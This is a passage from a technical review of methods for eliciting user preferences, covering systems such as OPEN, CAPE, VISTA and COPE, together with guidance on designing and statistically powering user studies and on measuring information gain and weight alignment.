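2. GPT-4 ranks the features by importance. The ranking sets the starting belief about the weights. All weights have an average of zero, but those of highly ranked features have a wider spread. OPEN thus assumes that people differ most on the important features, without assuming that they like them.
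3. The Bayesian model considers imaginary articles that each have two of the ten features. There are 45 such articles and 990 ways to pair them. The model picks the pair with the highest information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns the pair into a question in plain English and makes up an example article for each option.
5. The user picks an option, and the Bayesian model updates its belief about the weights, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
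6. To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 reads them and gives each feature a value. The Bayesian model combines these values with its belief about the weights to predict which article the user would prefer.

The study used only the article domain. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between two *New York Times* articles in each of 15 test comparisons. Handa and colleagues scored the predictions by a time-weighted gain in accuracy. They crossed several sources of questions with two predictors. The table shows the number of people in each condition.

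| Source of the questions | OPEN's Bayesian model predicts | GPT-4 predicts |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 44 | 44 |
| GPT-4, pairwise | 48 | 41 |
| GPT-4, open-ended | not possible | 39 |
| OPEN, as bare lists of feature values | 39 | not tested |

The first row of the table compares inference methods on the same kind of questions. OPEN's Bayesian model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did, so people's answers contained information that GPT-4 did not use. The left-hand column compares the questions themselves, with the Bayesian model making all the predictions. OPEN's questions led to better results than GPT-4's pairwise ones, so calculating each question's value helped, even though GPT-4 had the same list of features and could see the whole conversation.

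Open-ended questions did far better than pairwise questions from either source, but only when GPT-4 made the predictions. OPEN's questions with its Bayesian predictor had the best score overall. That predictor can't take free text as input, so it is unknown how open-ended questions would do with a comparable one. The result supports OPEN as a complete system more strongly than it supports pairwise questions in general.

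OPEN learned much less from participants who saw its queries as bare lists of feature values, with a key to what each feature meant, than from those who saw them in plain wording. One participant who saw the lists wrote that they had been "thoroughly confused". Participants who answered GPT-4's open-ended questions complained that it kept repeating itself. On average, people found all the methods about equally demanding.

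Handa and colleagues also tried a much quicker way to learn preferences, asking people to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted the test choices poorly. OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers kept the order of its learned weights but discarded their sizes. Knowing that someone cares more about science than politics isn't enough to predict whether they will choose an article about science or one about both politics and food.

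OPEN's list of features is still fixed once the conversation begins, so no later question can bring in something that GPT-4 left out.

### What other users can teach the system

OPEN learns about each weight almost from scratch, but preferences often go together. Someone who wants detailed explanations may also want worked examples. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that learns such patterns from the complete preference profiles of earlier users. It then asks a new user a few questions and predicts the rest of their profile. A language model uses the profile to tailor its answer to the user's actual question, such as one about medicine or mathematics.

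One version of CAPE sorts users into types. Suppose half of all users are casual readers and half are formal ones, and that 90% of casual readers but only 20% of formal ones like a conversational tone. A user who says they dislike that tone has an 11% chance of being a casual reader, calculated as for the hurried and cautious users in the first section. If 80% of casual readers and 10% of formal ones like humour, the chance that this user likes humour falls from 45% to about 18%, although CAPE never asked about it. CAPE picks the next question by how much the answer should reveal about the user, or by how uncertain the answer is.

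Bose and colleagues tested CAPE only on simulated users. Each user cared about two to four criteria, and CAPE could ask about 5 of 15 criteria. The researchers scored the final answers on a scale where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. CAPE averaged 80.8%, and a language model trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for the final answer) averaged 68.5%. When two users gave different answers to the same question, CAPE changed its next question 39–62% of the time, depending on the domain, compared with 0–28% for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

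Much of CAPE's score comes from knowing what people usually want. Assuming that every user had average preferences, without asking anything, scored 75.5% across the four domains and between 72% and 82% in each. Asking five questions added about five points. Choosing the questions adaptively contributed even less, since five adaptive questions worked about as well as six random ones. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned connections between preferences, asking more questions hardly helped, because most questions concerned things the user didn't care about.

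Adapting questions to the user's answers isn't enough by itself. In the mathematics domain, one language model trained for general conversation adapted more often than CAPE, 44% of the time against 39%, but scored only 26%. Bose and colleagues also cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences made the final answer fit the user worse than a generic one.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the language model's questions directly. They started with complete descriptions of film viewers' tastes and removed one piece of information at a time, beginning with the most specific. For each missing piece, a large model wrote a question that would recover it. They then trained a smaller model on these questions in reverse order, so that it learned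 to ask about genres first and details such as special effects later.

This study also used only simulated users. After up to ten questions, Montazeralghaem and colleagues compared the reconstructed profile with the true one on ROUGE and BLEU, two measures of how much wording two texts share. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. Some of this gain may come from learning which topics these particular profiles contain. They built the general-to-specific order of questions into the training, so the study doesn't show that people would find it helpful.

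### Values from a short survey

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to infer broader values, such as attitudes to religion or immigration. It represents a person by 32 numbers, each with an estimate of its uncertainty, and uses them to steer a language model's answers towards that person's views. From existing surveys, it picks the question whose answer should reveal most about how the person would answer a set of target questions. It stops when the best remaining question looks much less useful than the best one did at the start.

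Xu and colleagues tested VISTA mainly on stored answers from 848 people in the World Values Survey, none of which they had used to train the system. They revealed each person's answers to VISTA one at a time, as if it were interviewing them. VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 possible questions, when it had achieved 93.5% of the accuracy gain from knowing all of a person's answers. It had achieved 70.1% of that gain after two questions.

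The standard method for adaptive questionnaires places everyone on a single scale, which suits an ability test better than a survey of many different values. With its own stopping rule, it achieved at most 42.2% of the full gain. VISTA's advantage in accuracy, however, was only 1.65 percentage points. This suggests that even a person's full set of answers added only about three points, because many answers are easy to guess from what most people think.

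VISTA did less well on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans about their opinions and general beliefs about the world. It stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions, when it had achieved 62.5% of the full gain. The standard method used almost all of its ten-question budget and achieved 58.3%, which was not significantly different. Nobody in either test took the shorter survey. People might answer differently when the questions come in another order, and their answers may not match what they do. Xu and colleagues also tested VISTA on simulated food choices, where it stopped after 14.7 of 20 comparisons with 95.6% of the full gain.

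### Letting users correct the model

A system that describes its conclusions in words can ask the user to check them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) does this for a model that learns from choices between two options. Such models often represent each option as thousands of numbers, which a neural network computes from the text, and learn a weight for each number. After a few choices, countless combinations of weights fit those choices equally well, and no user could check them.

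Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condense them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The language model then compared options on each dimension, and the researchers used these comparisons to find a matching direction in the thousands of numbers that represent each option. The preference model had to learn only ten weights, one for each direction.

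In two preregistered studies, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, with 20 choices each. Some participants only made choices. The others also saw three conclusions that the model would draw from each choice, for example that they like emotional films. One group could keep or delete each conclusion, and another could change it on a five-step scale. The system combined the choices and corrections by finding the weights $w$ that minimise

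$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-\bar w\rVert^2$$

The first term favours weights that explain the choices, and the second penalises extreme weights. The third pulls the weights towards $\bar w$, the weights implied by the user's corrections, with a strength set by $\mu$.

| Change in accuracy on held-out choices | Moral dilemmas | Films |
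|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions, compared with ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding the option to keep or delete conclusions | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding the five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All of these differences except the −0.7 were significant. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, though. Ten dimensions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for compressing data, predicted people's choices about as well as the named ones for films and somewhat less well for dilemmas. So the main advantage of named dimensions is that people can read them, with no loss of accuracy. Corrections helped most after only a few choices, when the model had little other information.

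People preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even where correcting did not improve predictions. The preference was stronger for films than for dilemmas, including in the group that could only keep or delete conclusions, where accuracy didn't rise. The comparison isn't quite exact, because the profiles people saw used a fixed $\mu$ that turned out to be too large, while Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy with settings tuned afterwards. Still, a user's approval of a profile is poor evidence that it predicts their choices. The system did not choose its questions actively, which Wojtowicz and colleagues leave to future work.

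### Asking about attributes or showing examples

A film recommender can ask about attributes, such as which genres someone likes, or it can show them two films and ask which they prefer. OPEN combines the two by describing each option's features and adding an example article. In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied when each approach works better by asking 328 people to choose between ready-made replies from a recommender in eight scenarios, where a user's wishes ranged from vague to specific. People mostly chose questions about attributes when the wishes were vague, and chose concrete items more often as the wishes became clearer. Only 21% thought questions about attributes would work in every situation, and 25% thought the same of items.

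This order makes sense. Someone with no idea what to watch may not recognise the titles, while someone who wants a light-hearted fantasy film can learn more from two examples than from another question about genres. But participants chose the reply they liked for an imaginary user, and the study did not measure which kind of question gave the recommender more information.

Xia and colleagues then had people label the strategy in stored conversations about films. The labellers often disagreed about whether the recommender needed to ask about preferences, with an agreement score of 0.244, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they agreed that it needed to ask, the most common choice, at 47%, was a mixture of attributes and items.

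The researchers used these labels to train COPE, a recommender with separate components for asking questions, recommending films and general conversation. On stored conversations, the right film was among its top ten suggestions 31.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the best competing system. However, a version without the specialised components for asking and recommending reached 33.5%. The full system more often identified which of two replies people had preferred (60.4% against 52.5%). The separate components therefore did not improve the recommendations, though they may have improved the conversation.

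### What a question does to the person who answers it

Users don't always want to answer questions. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), participants saw three possible replies to a user's message: a direct answer, an ordinary follow-up question and a question meant to explore the topic. They most often preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, although the exploratory questions more often made them want to keep thinking about the topic. They were most open to questions when the user was asking for advice or working on something creative.

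Most of the studies above fixed the number of questions or the time, so they couldn't show when users would have lost patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a preregistered study that lets participants choose when to stop. They see a picture and describe it so that an image generator can recreate it. They can then answer as many of the assistant's questions as they like, up to 15, before it produces the image. A bonus for good results gives them a reason not to skip the questions.

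Questions can have a drawback even when users welcome them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a flat or arranging a dinner. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person received one correct answer and two that broke a requirement in the instructions. The instructions for buying a smart lock, for example, required installation within a week, and the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves or have someone do it.

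People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking its answers, asked for fewer changes and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher. Its answers also fitted their stated preferences, so the study doesn't show whether being asked questions or getting better-fitting answers made them less careful.

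Participants were also more likely to miss an error in a part of the task that the assistant had asked about than in a part it hadn't. For example, if an assistant asks how someone wants a lock installed and follows that preference but books the work too late, the person is more likely to miss the mistake.

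## How to design a study that compares elicitation methods

Satisfaction is a poor basis for comparing elicitation methods. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more of its faulty answers unchanged (52% versus 39%). A method that asks questions could therefore get better ratings without learning more about the person. Decisions that researchers make before anyone answers a query largely determine whether a study can separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of what the method learned.

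### What differs and what stays the same

An elicitation method combines a rule for choosing queries, a form of query, a response model and an algorithm that learns from the answers. If two methods differ in all four, researchers can't tell which difference made one better, so the cleanest comparison changes only one part. In their 2019 study of information gain and volume removal, Bıyık and colleagues gave both methods the same features, response model and collection of ready-made pairs, so only the acquisition function differed. For a similar reason, Handa and colleagues tested several sources of questions with each of two predictors.

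Some studies can't use the same learning algorithm for every elicitation method, because an algorithm built for ratings, for example, can't directly use rankings. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways for people to guide a system that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photos, including rating one result, choosing between two and ranking several. The study needed three learning algorithms, and it checked in simulations that they performed about equally well. This makes it less likely that the choice of algorithm gave some methods an unfair advantage, but simulated answers can't show whether the algorithms handle real people's mistakes equally well.

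Researchers also need to control what participants see. Zheng and colleagues assembled the assistant's answers from 72 paragraphs prepared in advance and showed both groups the same ten-second display of the assistant "searching". But the study could not separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting better-fitting answers. That would have required a third group that answered the questions and then received an answer that ignored their replies.

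Each method also needs the same budget, measured in either queries or minutes. The robotics studies usually fix the number of queries, while GATE and OPEN gave everyone five minutes. This choice can change which method performs best. In the study by Ou and colleagues, people took longer over each screen when it showed more options, so an interface for ranking several results could do well when the number of screens is fixed but poorly when the time is fixed. Participants could also stop whenever they were satisfied, from the fifth round up to the twentieth. That resembles ordinary use, but the final results then rest on different amounts of data.

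The baseline determines what a comparison can show. Beating random queries shows that choosing the queries helped, but a method has to beat the best earlier one to show progress. The method in *CRED* (2026) chooses which movements to compare and also rearranges the scene, such as the objects on a table. One of its baselines used information gain to choose from randomly generated movements. CRED might have beaten this baseline just by showing more varied scenes, so the researchers randomly varied the baseline's scenes too. In simulation on a navigation task, CRED beat every other baseline with random scenes but not this one. When 25 people did the same task, the reward function learned by CRED had a median correlation of 0.78 with the true one, compared with 0.57 for the baseline. The researchers attribute the baseline's lower correlation to random movements that people found hard to interpret,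 a difficulty that the simulated users did not have.

### Testing every method on the same choices

Comparing active methods by how well each model predicts the answers to its own queries would penalise the methods that ask the best questions and favour those that ask obvious ones. In the example from the first section, a robot couldn't tell whether its user was hurried or cautious. When it asked the user to choose between a fast movement and a careful one, its best guess at the answer had only a 55% chance of being right. When one of the two movements was better in both speed and clearance, its guess had an 84% chance of being right, but the answer gave it no information.

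Researchers need to test every model on the same held-out choices. If each participant trains both models, the same test answers can be used to score both, so any mistakes in them affect the two scores alike. If different people train each model, they should all answer the same test questions and be randomly assigned to a method so that the groups are comparable. The test pairs should not come from one method's queries, since that could favour the method trained on similar pairs. When the true weights are known, researchers can also compare each model's learned weights with them.

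### Who takes part, and what to decide in advance

The robotics studies mostly recruit young people. The 25 participants in the CRED study came from a university campus and were aged 20 to 39, and the 12 in the study by Merker and colleagues had an average age of 23.8. Older people, or people who would depend on an assistive robot, may find different queries easy to answer.

Online platforms supply larger samples, but researchers have to decide whose data to trust. Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people and kept 360. Some of their criteria used people's record on the platform, which the experiment can't affect. Others used behaviour during the study, such as spending more than three seconds on each round of text summaries. Using behaviour during the study to exclude people is riskier. If one interface is so tedious that more people click through it, excluding them removes evidence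 against that interface and leaves groups that differ in the kinds of people they contain.

Some participants also let a chatbot answer for them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites estimates that between 5% and 35% of online respondents use language models. This could distort a comparison of elicitation methods, because it is easier to have a chatbot answer an open-ended question than compare two videos of a robot. Answers to the open-ended questions would then reflect the chatbot's preferences more often than the video comparisons would.

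A small pilot can show whether a measure can detect a difference. Zheng and colleagues first tried two kinds of planted error on 21 people. Six noticed an answer that broke a stated requirement, but only one noticed a factual error. If hardly anyone in either group notices an error, the groups can't differ much, so the main study used only broken requirements.

Preregistration means recording the design and the main analysis before collecting data. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a 1,475-person experiment on group decisions, registered both and then listed its departures from the plan. For an elicitation study, the plan should name the main measure, the number of queries after which the methods will be compared, the exclusion rules and the number of participants. Otherwise researchers could look at a learning curve and report the point where their method was furthest ahead.

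Testing many outcomes causes a similar problem. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%, because $1-0.95^6 = 0.26$. Holm's correction deals with this by setting the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxing it for each larger one. With three tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05. Testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

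### One method per person, or all of them

Each participant tries one method in a between-subject design and all of the methods in a within-subject design. GATE and OPEN used between-subject designs, while most of the robot studies in this report used within-subject ones.

The main advantage of a within-subject design is that each person tries both methods, so differences between people, such as how carefully they answer, cancel out. According to *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025), this requires three extra assumptions: everyone completes every condition, nothing else changes over time, and the effect of one condition doesn't carry over into the next. Fatigue and practice violate the second assumption.

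Carry-over is a particular concern in preference elicitation because answering questions helps people work out what they want. Someone who has already compared 20 ways of carrying coffee has probably decided how much the laptop matters. The second method then gets more consistent answers, regardless of how good it is.

Seeing several conditions can also change how people judge each of them. List describes an experiment by Uri Gneezy in which people rated a car salesman's lie that cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of the people who saw only the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both, presumably because it looked mild beside the $1,000 lie. Similarly, a query may seem easy only because the previous method's queries were very hard.

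The usual remedy for order effects is to randomise or balance the order in which participants use the methods. If half start with method A and half with method B, practice and fatigue affect both methods equally on average. But this doesn't help when one method has a larger effect than the other on the results of whichever method follows. Suppose that A correctly predicts 75% of held-out choices and B predicts 70% when each comes first. Answering A's queries makes people more consistent and adds 4 points to the next method's score, while answering B's adds only 1. With balanced orders, A averages 75.5% and B averages 72%, so the study finds a difference of 3.5 points instead of 5 because A's queries raised B's score more than B's raised A's.

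Researchers can look for carry-over by checking whether the difference between methods depends on the order in which people tried them. They can also analyse only the method that each person tried first, which turns the study into a smaller between-subjects one. A longer break between methods reduces carry-over, but it also gives people more time to change their minds for unrelated reasons.

Four conditions can be ordered in 24 ways, too many for a small study to balance. A Williams Latin square needs only four orders: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each condition appears once in each position and comes directly after each of the others once.

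A study of queries can go further and interleave the two methods, mixing their queries in a random sequence while each method learns only from the answers to its own. Fatigue and practice then affect both methods at every stage, and participants can't tell which method a query came from. List recommends within-subject designs most strongly when people don't notice the different conditions, and interleaving comes close to that because the source of each query is hidden. However, participants can't say afterwards which method was more tiring, and a moderately difficult query may still seem easy after a pair of options that nobody could tell apart.

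Hiding the source in this way is a form of blinding, which matters because people who can guess which method the researchers favour may try to help it do well. Participants can't be blinded to methods that look different, such as an open-ended question and a choice between two videos. A between-subject design then offers some protection, because participants don't know what the alternative was. Researchers can also keep the final judgement blind by showing the learned behaviours under neutral labels, in random positions.

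A study can combine between-participant and within-participant designs. Zheng and colleagues varied between participants whether the assistant asked questions. In the group that was asked questions, they also varied within participants whether an error was in a part of the task that a question had addressed. They wrote 18 schedules and gave each to ten people, five per group. Each of the 18 planted errors appeared in two schedules, once in a part with a question and once in a part without one, so an unusually obvious error could not favour either condition.

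### How many people a study needs

The power of a study is the chance that it finds a significant difference when there really is one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. For a between-subject comparison with $n$ people per group, the smallest difference that meets this aim is approximately

$$d = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is measured in standard deviations of people's scores. The square root is the standard error of the difference between the two group averages. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and adding 0.84 gives a true difference of $d$ an 80% chance of producing a significant result. With 40 people per group, $d$ is about 0.63. If prediction accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, a study of this size can reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points. With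 25 people per group, $d$ is about 0.79. The groups in the OPEN and GATE studies were roughly these two sizes.

In a within-subject study, the 2 in the formula becomes $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between participants' scores with the two methods. The table assumes $\rho = 0.5$.

| People who try each method | Between-subject | Within-subject |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
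| 40 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many people the smallest studies need. The total for a between-subject study is twice the number in its column, because each person tries only one of the two methods. To detect a difference of 0.63, a between-subject study needs 80 people, while a within-subject study needs about 20, or about 10 if the correlation is 0.75.

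*Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger, 2014) reports similar ratios from simulations based on field experiments in which workers received a gift from their employer. With two rounds per person, a between-subject design needed about four times as many people as a within-subject design. With six rounds and little noise in the data, it needed about 12 times as many. More rounds average out each person's fluctuations, which helps both designs, but they don't remove the lasting differences between people that add noise to a between-subject comparison.

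A study's precision also depends on how many answers each person gives. *Power contours* (2019) examined data from eight kinds of experiment in psychology and neuroscience, and in every case results varied more from trial to trial than from person to person. If a model has a 70% chance of predicting each of a person's answers, its score on 15 held-out pairs has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points from chance alone. With 60 pairs, this falls to 6 points. More test pairs make each person's score more precise, but researchers can't use them to learn how other people would have responded.

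Many studies have fewer participants than these calculations call for. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey of user studies at a leading conference on human-computer interaction, where the median sample was 20 people and three quarters of studies had no more than 46. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests 0.4 standard deviations as a first estimate of the smallest effect worth finding in psychology. Detecting an effect that size takes more than 50 people even when everyone tries both conditions, and 100, 200 or more when the study compares groups or tests whether one factor changes the effect of another. A study with 20 people can detect a large difference, but a null result doesn't rule out a moderate one.

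### Assigned preferences and people's own

Experimenters can assign preferences to participants or let them use their own. Only assigned preferences give a known right answer to check the learned preferences against.

| | What a study can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned preferences | How close the learned reward function comes to the intended one, and how good the robot's behaviour is by that standard | Whether the method copes with vague, conflicting or changing wishes |
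| People's own preferences | How well the model predicts further choices, and whether people like the behaviour | How far the learned weights are from the true ones |

Assigning participants a goal can leave the trade-offs between its parts unspecified. In *CRED*'s navigation task, participants had to keep a delivery robot off asphalt, and they knew that crossing grass might use more energy. The researchers' true reward function penalised asphalt two and a half times as heavily as grass, but the instructions, as described, gave no ratio. Someone who took a long detour over grass to avoid a little asphalt would have followed the instructions but still lowered the method's score.

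People may also forget or ignore the goal. In the table task, a few participants' results were far from the rest, and the researchers suggest that these people may not have followed the instructions. Confusing queries or a poor learning algorithm could equally explain a low score. A short quiz on the instructions would help, as would a few queries where the assigned goal makes the answer obvious.

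Giving everyone the same goal also tests a method on only one set of preferences, however many people take part. The method might do well because that goal happens to suit it. Researchers could assign different goals to different participants, but the results would vary more. Simulations are a useful addition because they can cover many more goals. Bıyık and colleagues used both simulated users with many different sets of weights and real people who followed their own preferences.

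### Information gain against volume removal

The user study by Bıyık and colleagues had 15 participants for the simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a real Fetch robot arm. In each experiment, a participant answered 30 queries, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method each came from. After each query, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the choice was easy, and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

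To encourage consistent answers, the researchers described the features in plain language and had participants rank them before the first query. The ranking probably also reduced carry-over, since people did some of their thinking before either method began. The help was the same for both methods, so the comparison remains fair, but we learn less about users who haven't yet considered what they want. The ranking may also have prompted people to choose by their most important feature alone. Information gain's advantage could therefore be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

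People found the information gain queries easier in all three settings ($p<0.005$). The test was a two-sample t-test, which treats the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people. The published averages cover all queries and users. If the test pooled individual ratings in the same way, it used 225 ratings per method from only 15 people in a simulated task.

Fifteen ratings from one person are not independent. Suppose that ten participants found the information gain queries much easier and five found them slightly harder. More queries would measure these 15 opinions more precisely, but wouldn't show how often other people share them. A test that treats every rating as independent can therefore produce a p-value that is too small. It can also produce one that is too large, because it doesn't remove each person's tendency to give high or low ratings. The simple solution is to calculate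 each person's average for each method and test the 15 differences. Zheng and colleagues instead used a mixed-effects model, which estimated overall differences between participants and between scenarios, so it didn't treat their 540 observations as independent.

For the second question, Bıyık and colleagues did use a paired test. Volume removal produced more pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant for driving and tossing. This is stronger evidence than the ease ratings because the theory had predicted this specific defect.

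At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched the best trajectory according to each learned reward function. They rated how much they agreed that trajectory A fit their preferences better than trajectory B, where A came from the reward function learned with information gain. Average ratings significantly favored information gain in both tasks ($p<0.05$). The Fetch robot task did not include this test because computing the best trajectory would have taken too long.

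This rating doesn't show that either movement was good, because a person who dislikes both can still strongly prefer A. It also compares only one movement from each reward function in each task, and another starting position might have given a different result. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so if the information gain movement was always labelled A, the wording would have favoured it. Swapping the labels for half the participants would remove this problem.

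The user study had no random queries and no held-out choices. It supports the claim that information gain produces easier questions than volume removal and leads to behaviour that people prefer, but it doesn't show that either method beats random queries with real people.

### Corrected beliefs and explanations

Merker and colleagues used a two-by-two design to test two additions to information gain. The robot started with either the usual belief or the corrected one, and it either told participants which feature to focus on or gave no explanation. This design lets researchers measure the effect of each addition and whether one makes the other more effective.

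All 12 participants tried all four conditions. Each condition had two tasks with ten queries each, so every participant answered 80 queries. The participants' assigned preferences were to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. The robot had learned too little about the distance to the laptop in one task and about the distance to the person in the other. A Williams Latin square determined the order of the conditions, and half the participants in each condition started with the laptop task.

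The main measure was the true reward of the 20 movements the robot ranked highest after ten queries. The corrected belief and the explanation each raised this reward ($p<0.001$ for both), and each helped more when combined with the other ($p=0.002$). Compared with the standard method, the combination improved reward by 5.84 times the standard deviation of the differences between people. An effect that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with 12 participants.

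The figure is probably so large partly because the design left little room for people to differ. Everyone had the same goal, and the robot always started with a belief based on the same simulated demonstrations, generated with a single random seed. This makes the comparison sensitive, but the results apply to one goal and one set of demonstrations for each task. More participants would not have shown whether the advantage holds for other demonstrations. The robot also received the correct list of neglected features, so the user study did not test whether it could identify them itself.

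Adding an explanation also changes more than one thing. It directs the participant's attention to a feature, but in the method as Merker and colleagues define it, the robot also assumes that the answer depends only on that feature. This assumption affects which query the robot asks and how it interprets the reply. The study shows that the combination works, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the explanation itself from that of the changed response model.

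Explanations made queries easier to answer ($p=0.002$) and their purpose easier to understand ($p=0.026$), but did not significantly change whether people felt that the queries covered what mattered ($p=0.113$). With Holm's correction across these three scales, the result for understanding would miss significance, because 0.026 is above the threshold of 0.025.

Participants also reported their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100, and ranked the four conditions from 1 (best) to 4.

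| Condition | Average workload | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Usual belief | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected belief | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Usual belief with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Corrected belief with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The explanation significantly reduced workload, but the corrected belief had no detectable effect on it. A robot can evidently learn more from a person's answers without making the questions feel easier or harder.

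The rankings leaned towards the conditions with explanations, but the overall test found no significant difference ($p=0.231$), which is only weak evidence that people had no preference. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.12 for these rankings. According to the power analysis in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, a study with four conditions needs about 37 people to reliably detect an agreement of 0.10.

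Participants' comments suggest that real disagreement also contributed. One found it easier to teach the robot after hearing what it was unsure about, while another preferred to balance the features without guidance. The procedure also never showed participants the behaviour that the robot had learned, so they ranked the methods by the experience of answering and could not favour one for teaching the robot much more.

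Merker and colleagues also compared the workload in the two explanation conditions with that of 12 people from an earlier study, who had corrected a robot by physically guiding its arm. Physical demand was much lower for queries (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload (17.4 against 24.2) was not significant. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. With 12 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, so queries may well involve a lower overall workload despite the nonsignificant result.

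## Measuring what the questions teach and what they cost the user

The study by Merker and colleagues showed that a method can learn more from a person without becoming easier to use, so an evaluation has to measure learning and the burden on the user separately. Learning is harder to measure, because the figures a robot can calculate on its own depend on assumptions that may be wrong.

### Expected and realised information

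Information gain is a forecast. It averages over the answers a user might give, and the algorithm needs it before asking. Once the answer arrives, the robot can also calculate how far its uncertainty actually fell:

$$\text{realised information}=H(w)-H(w\mid q,Q)$$

Handa and colleagues point out that an algorithm can't choose queries by this quantity, since it depends on an answer the user hasn't given yet. The table shows both figures for the robot from the first section, which asks its user twice to choose between a fast and a careful movement. Before the second query, the user has answered "fast" once.

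| Query | Answer | Chance of the answer | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Realised information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fast | 0.55 | 1.00 bits | 0.68 bits | 0.32 bits |
| First | Careful | 0.45 | 1.00 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Second | Fast | 0.77 | 0.68 bits | 0.27 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Second | Careful | 0.23 | 0.68 bits | 0.94 bits | −0.26 bits |

Weighting each result by the probability of its answer gives an information gain of 0.40 bits for the first query and 0.26 bits for the second. Information gain is never negative, but realised information can be. If the user says "fast" and then "careful", the robot ends up less certain than it was after the first answer. But if the user is in fact cautious, the surprising second answer still moved the robot's belief towards the truth.

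The opposite can happen too, because the robot computes both figures with its own response model. Suppose the cautious user hates noise, the fast movement is quieter, and noise isn't on the robot's list of features. The user answers "fast" three times in a row. The robot now gives the hurried user a probability of 0.99 and calculates that it has gained 0.91 of the 1 bit it was missing, even though it has identified the wrong user. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the human.

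Comparing methods by bits is also unfair, since it favours whichever method picks its queries to maximise them. A fair comparison needs a reference that doesn't depend on the robot's belief, such as the user's true weights or choices the robot hasn't learned from.

### Weight alignment

When researchers know the true weights $w^*$, they can compare them with the learned weights $\hat w$ by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

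$$\text{alignment}=\frac{w^*\cdot\hat w}{\lVert w^*\rVert\,\lVert\hat w\rVert}$$

The hurried user's true weights are 3.2 for speed and 1.0 for clearance. Suppose the robot has learned 2.0 and 1.5. Then

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{3.2\times2.0+1.0\times1.5}{\sqrt{3.2^2+1.0^2}\,\sqrt{2.0^2+1.5^2}}=\frac{7.9}{3.35\times2.5}\approx0.94$$

The two sets of weights point about 20 degrees apart. A score of 0 means that the weights are at right angles, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions, so the robot has every preference reversed.

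High alignment scores are easier to get than they seem. If the robot mistook the hurried user for the cautious one, with weights of 1.0 and 2.4, the alignment would still be 0.64. This doesn't mean that the robot is 64% right, since it would choose the careful movement for someone who wants the fast one. When all the weights are positive, as they are here, no estimate can score below 0.

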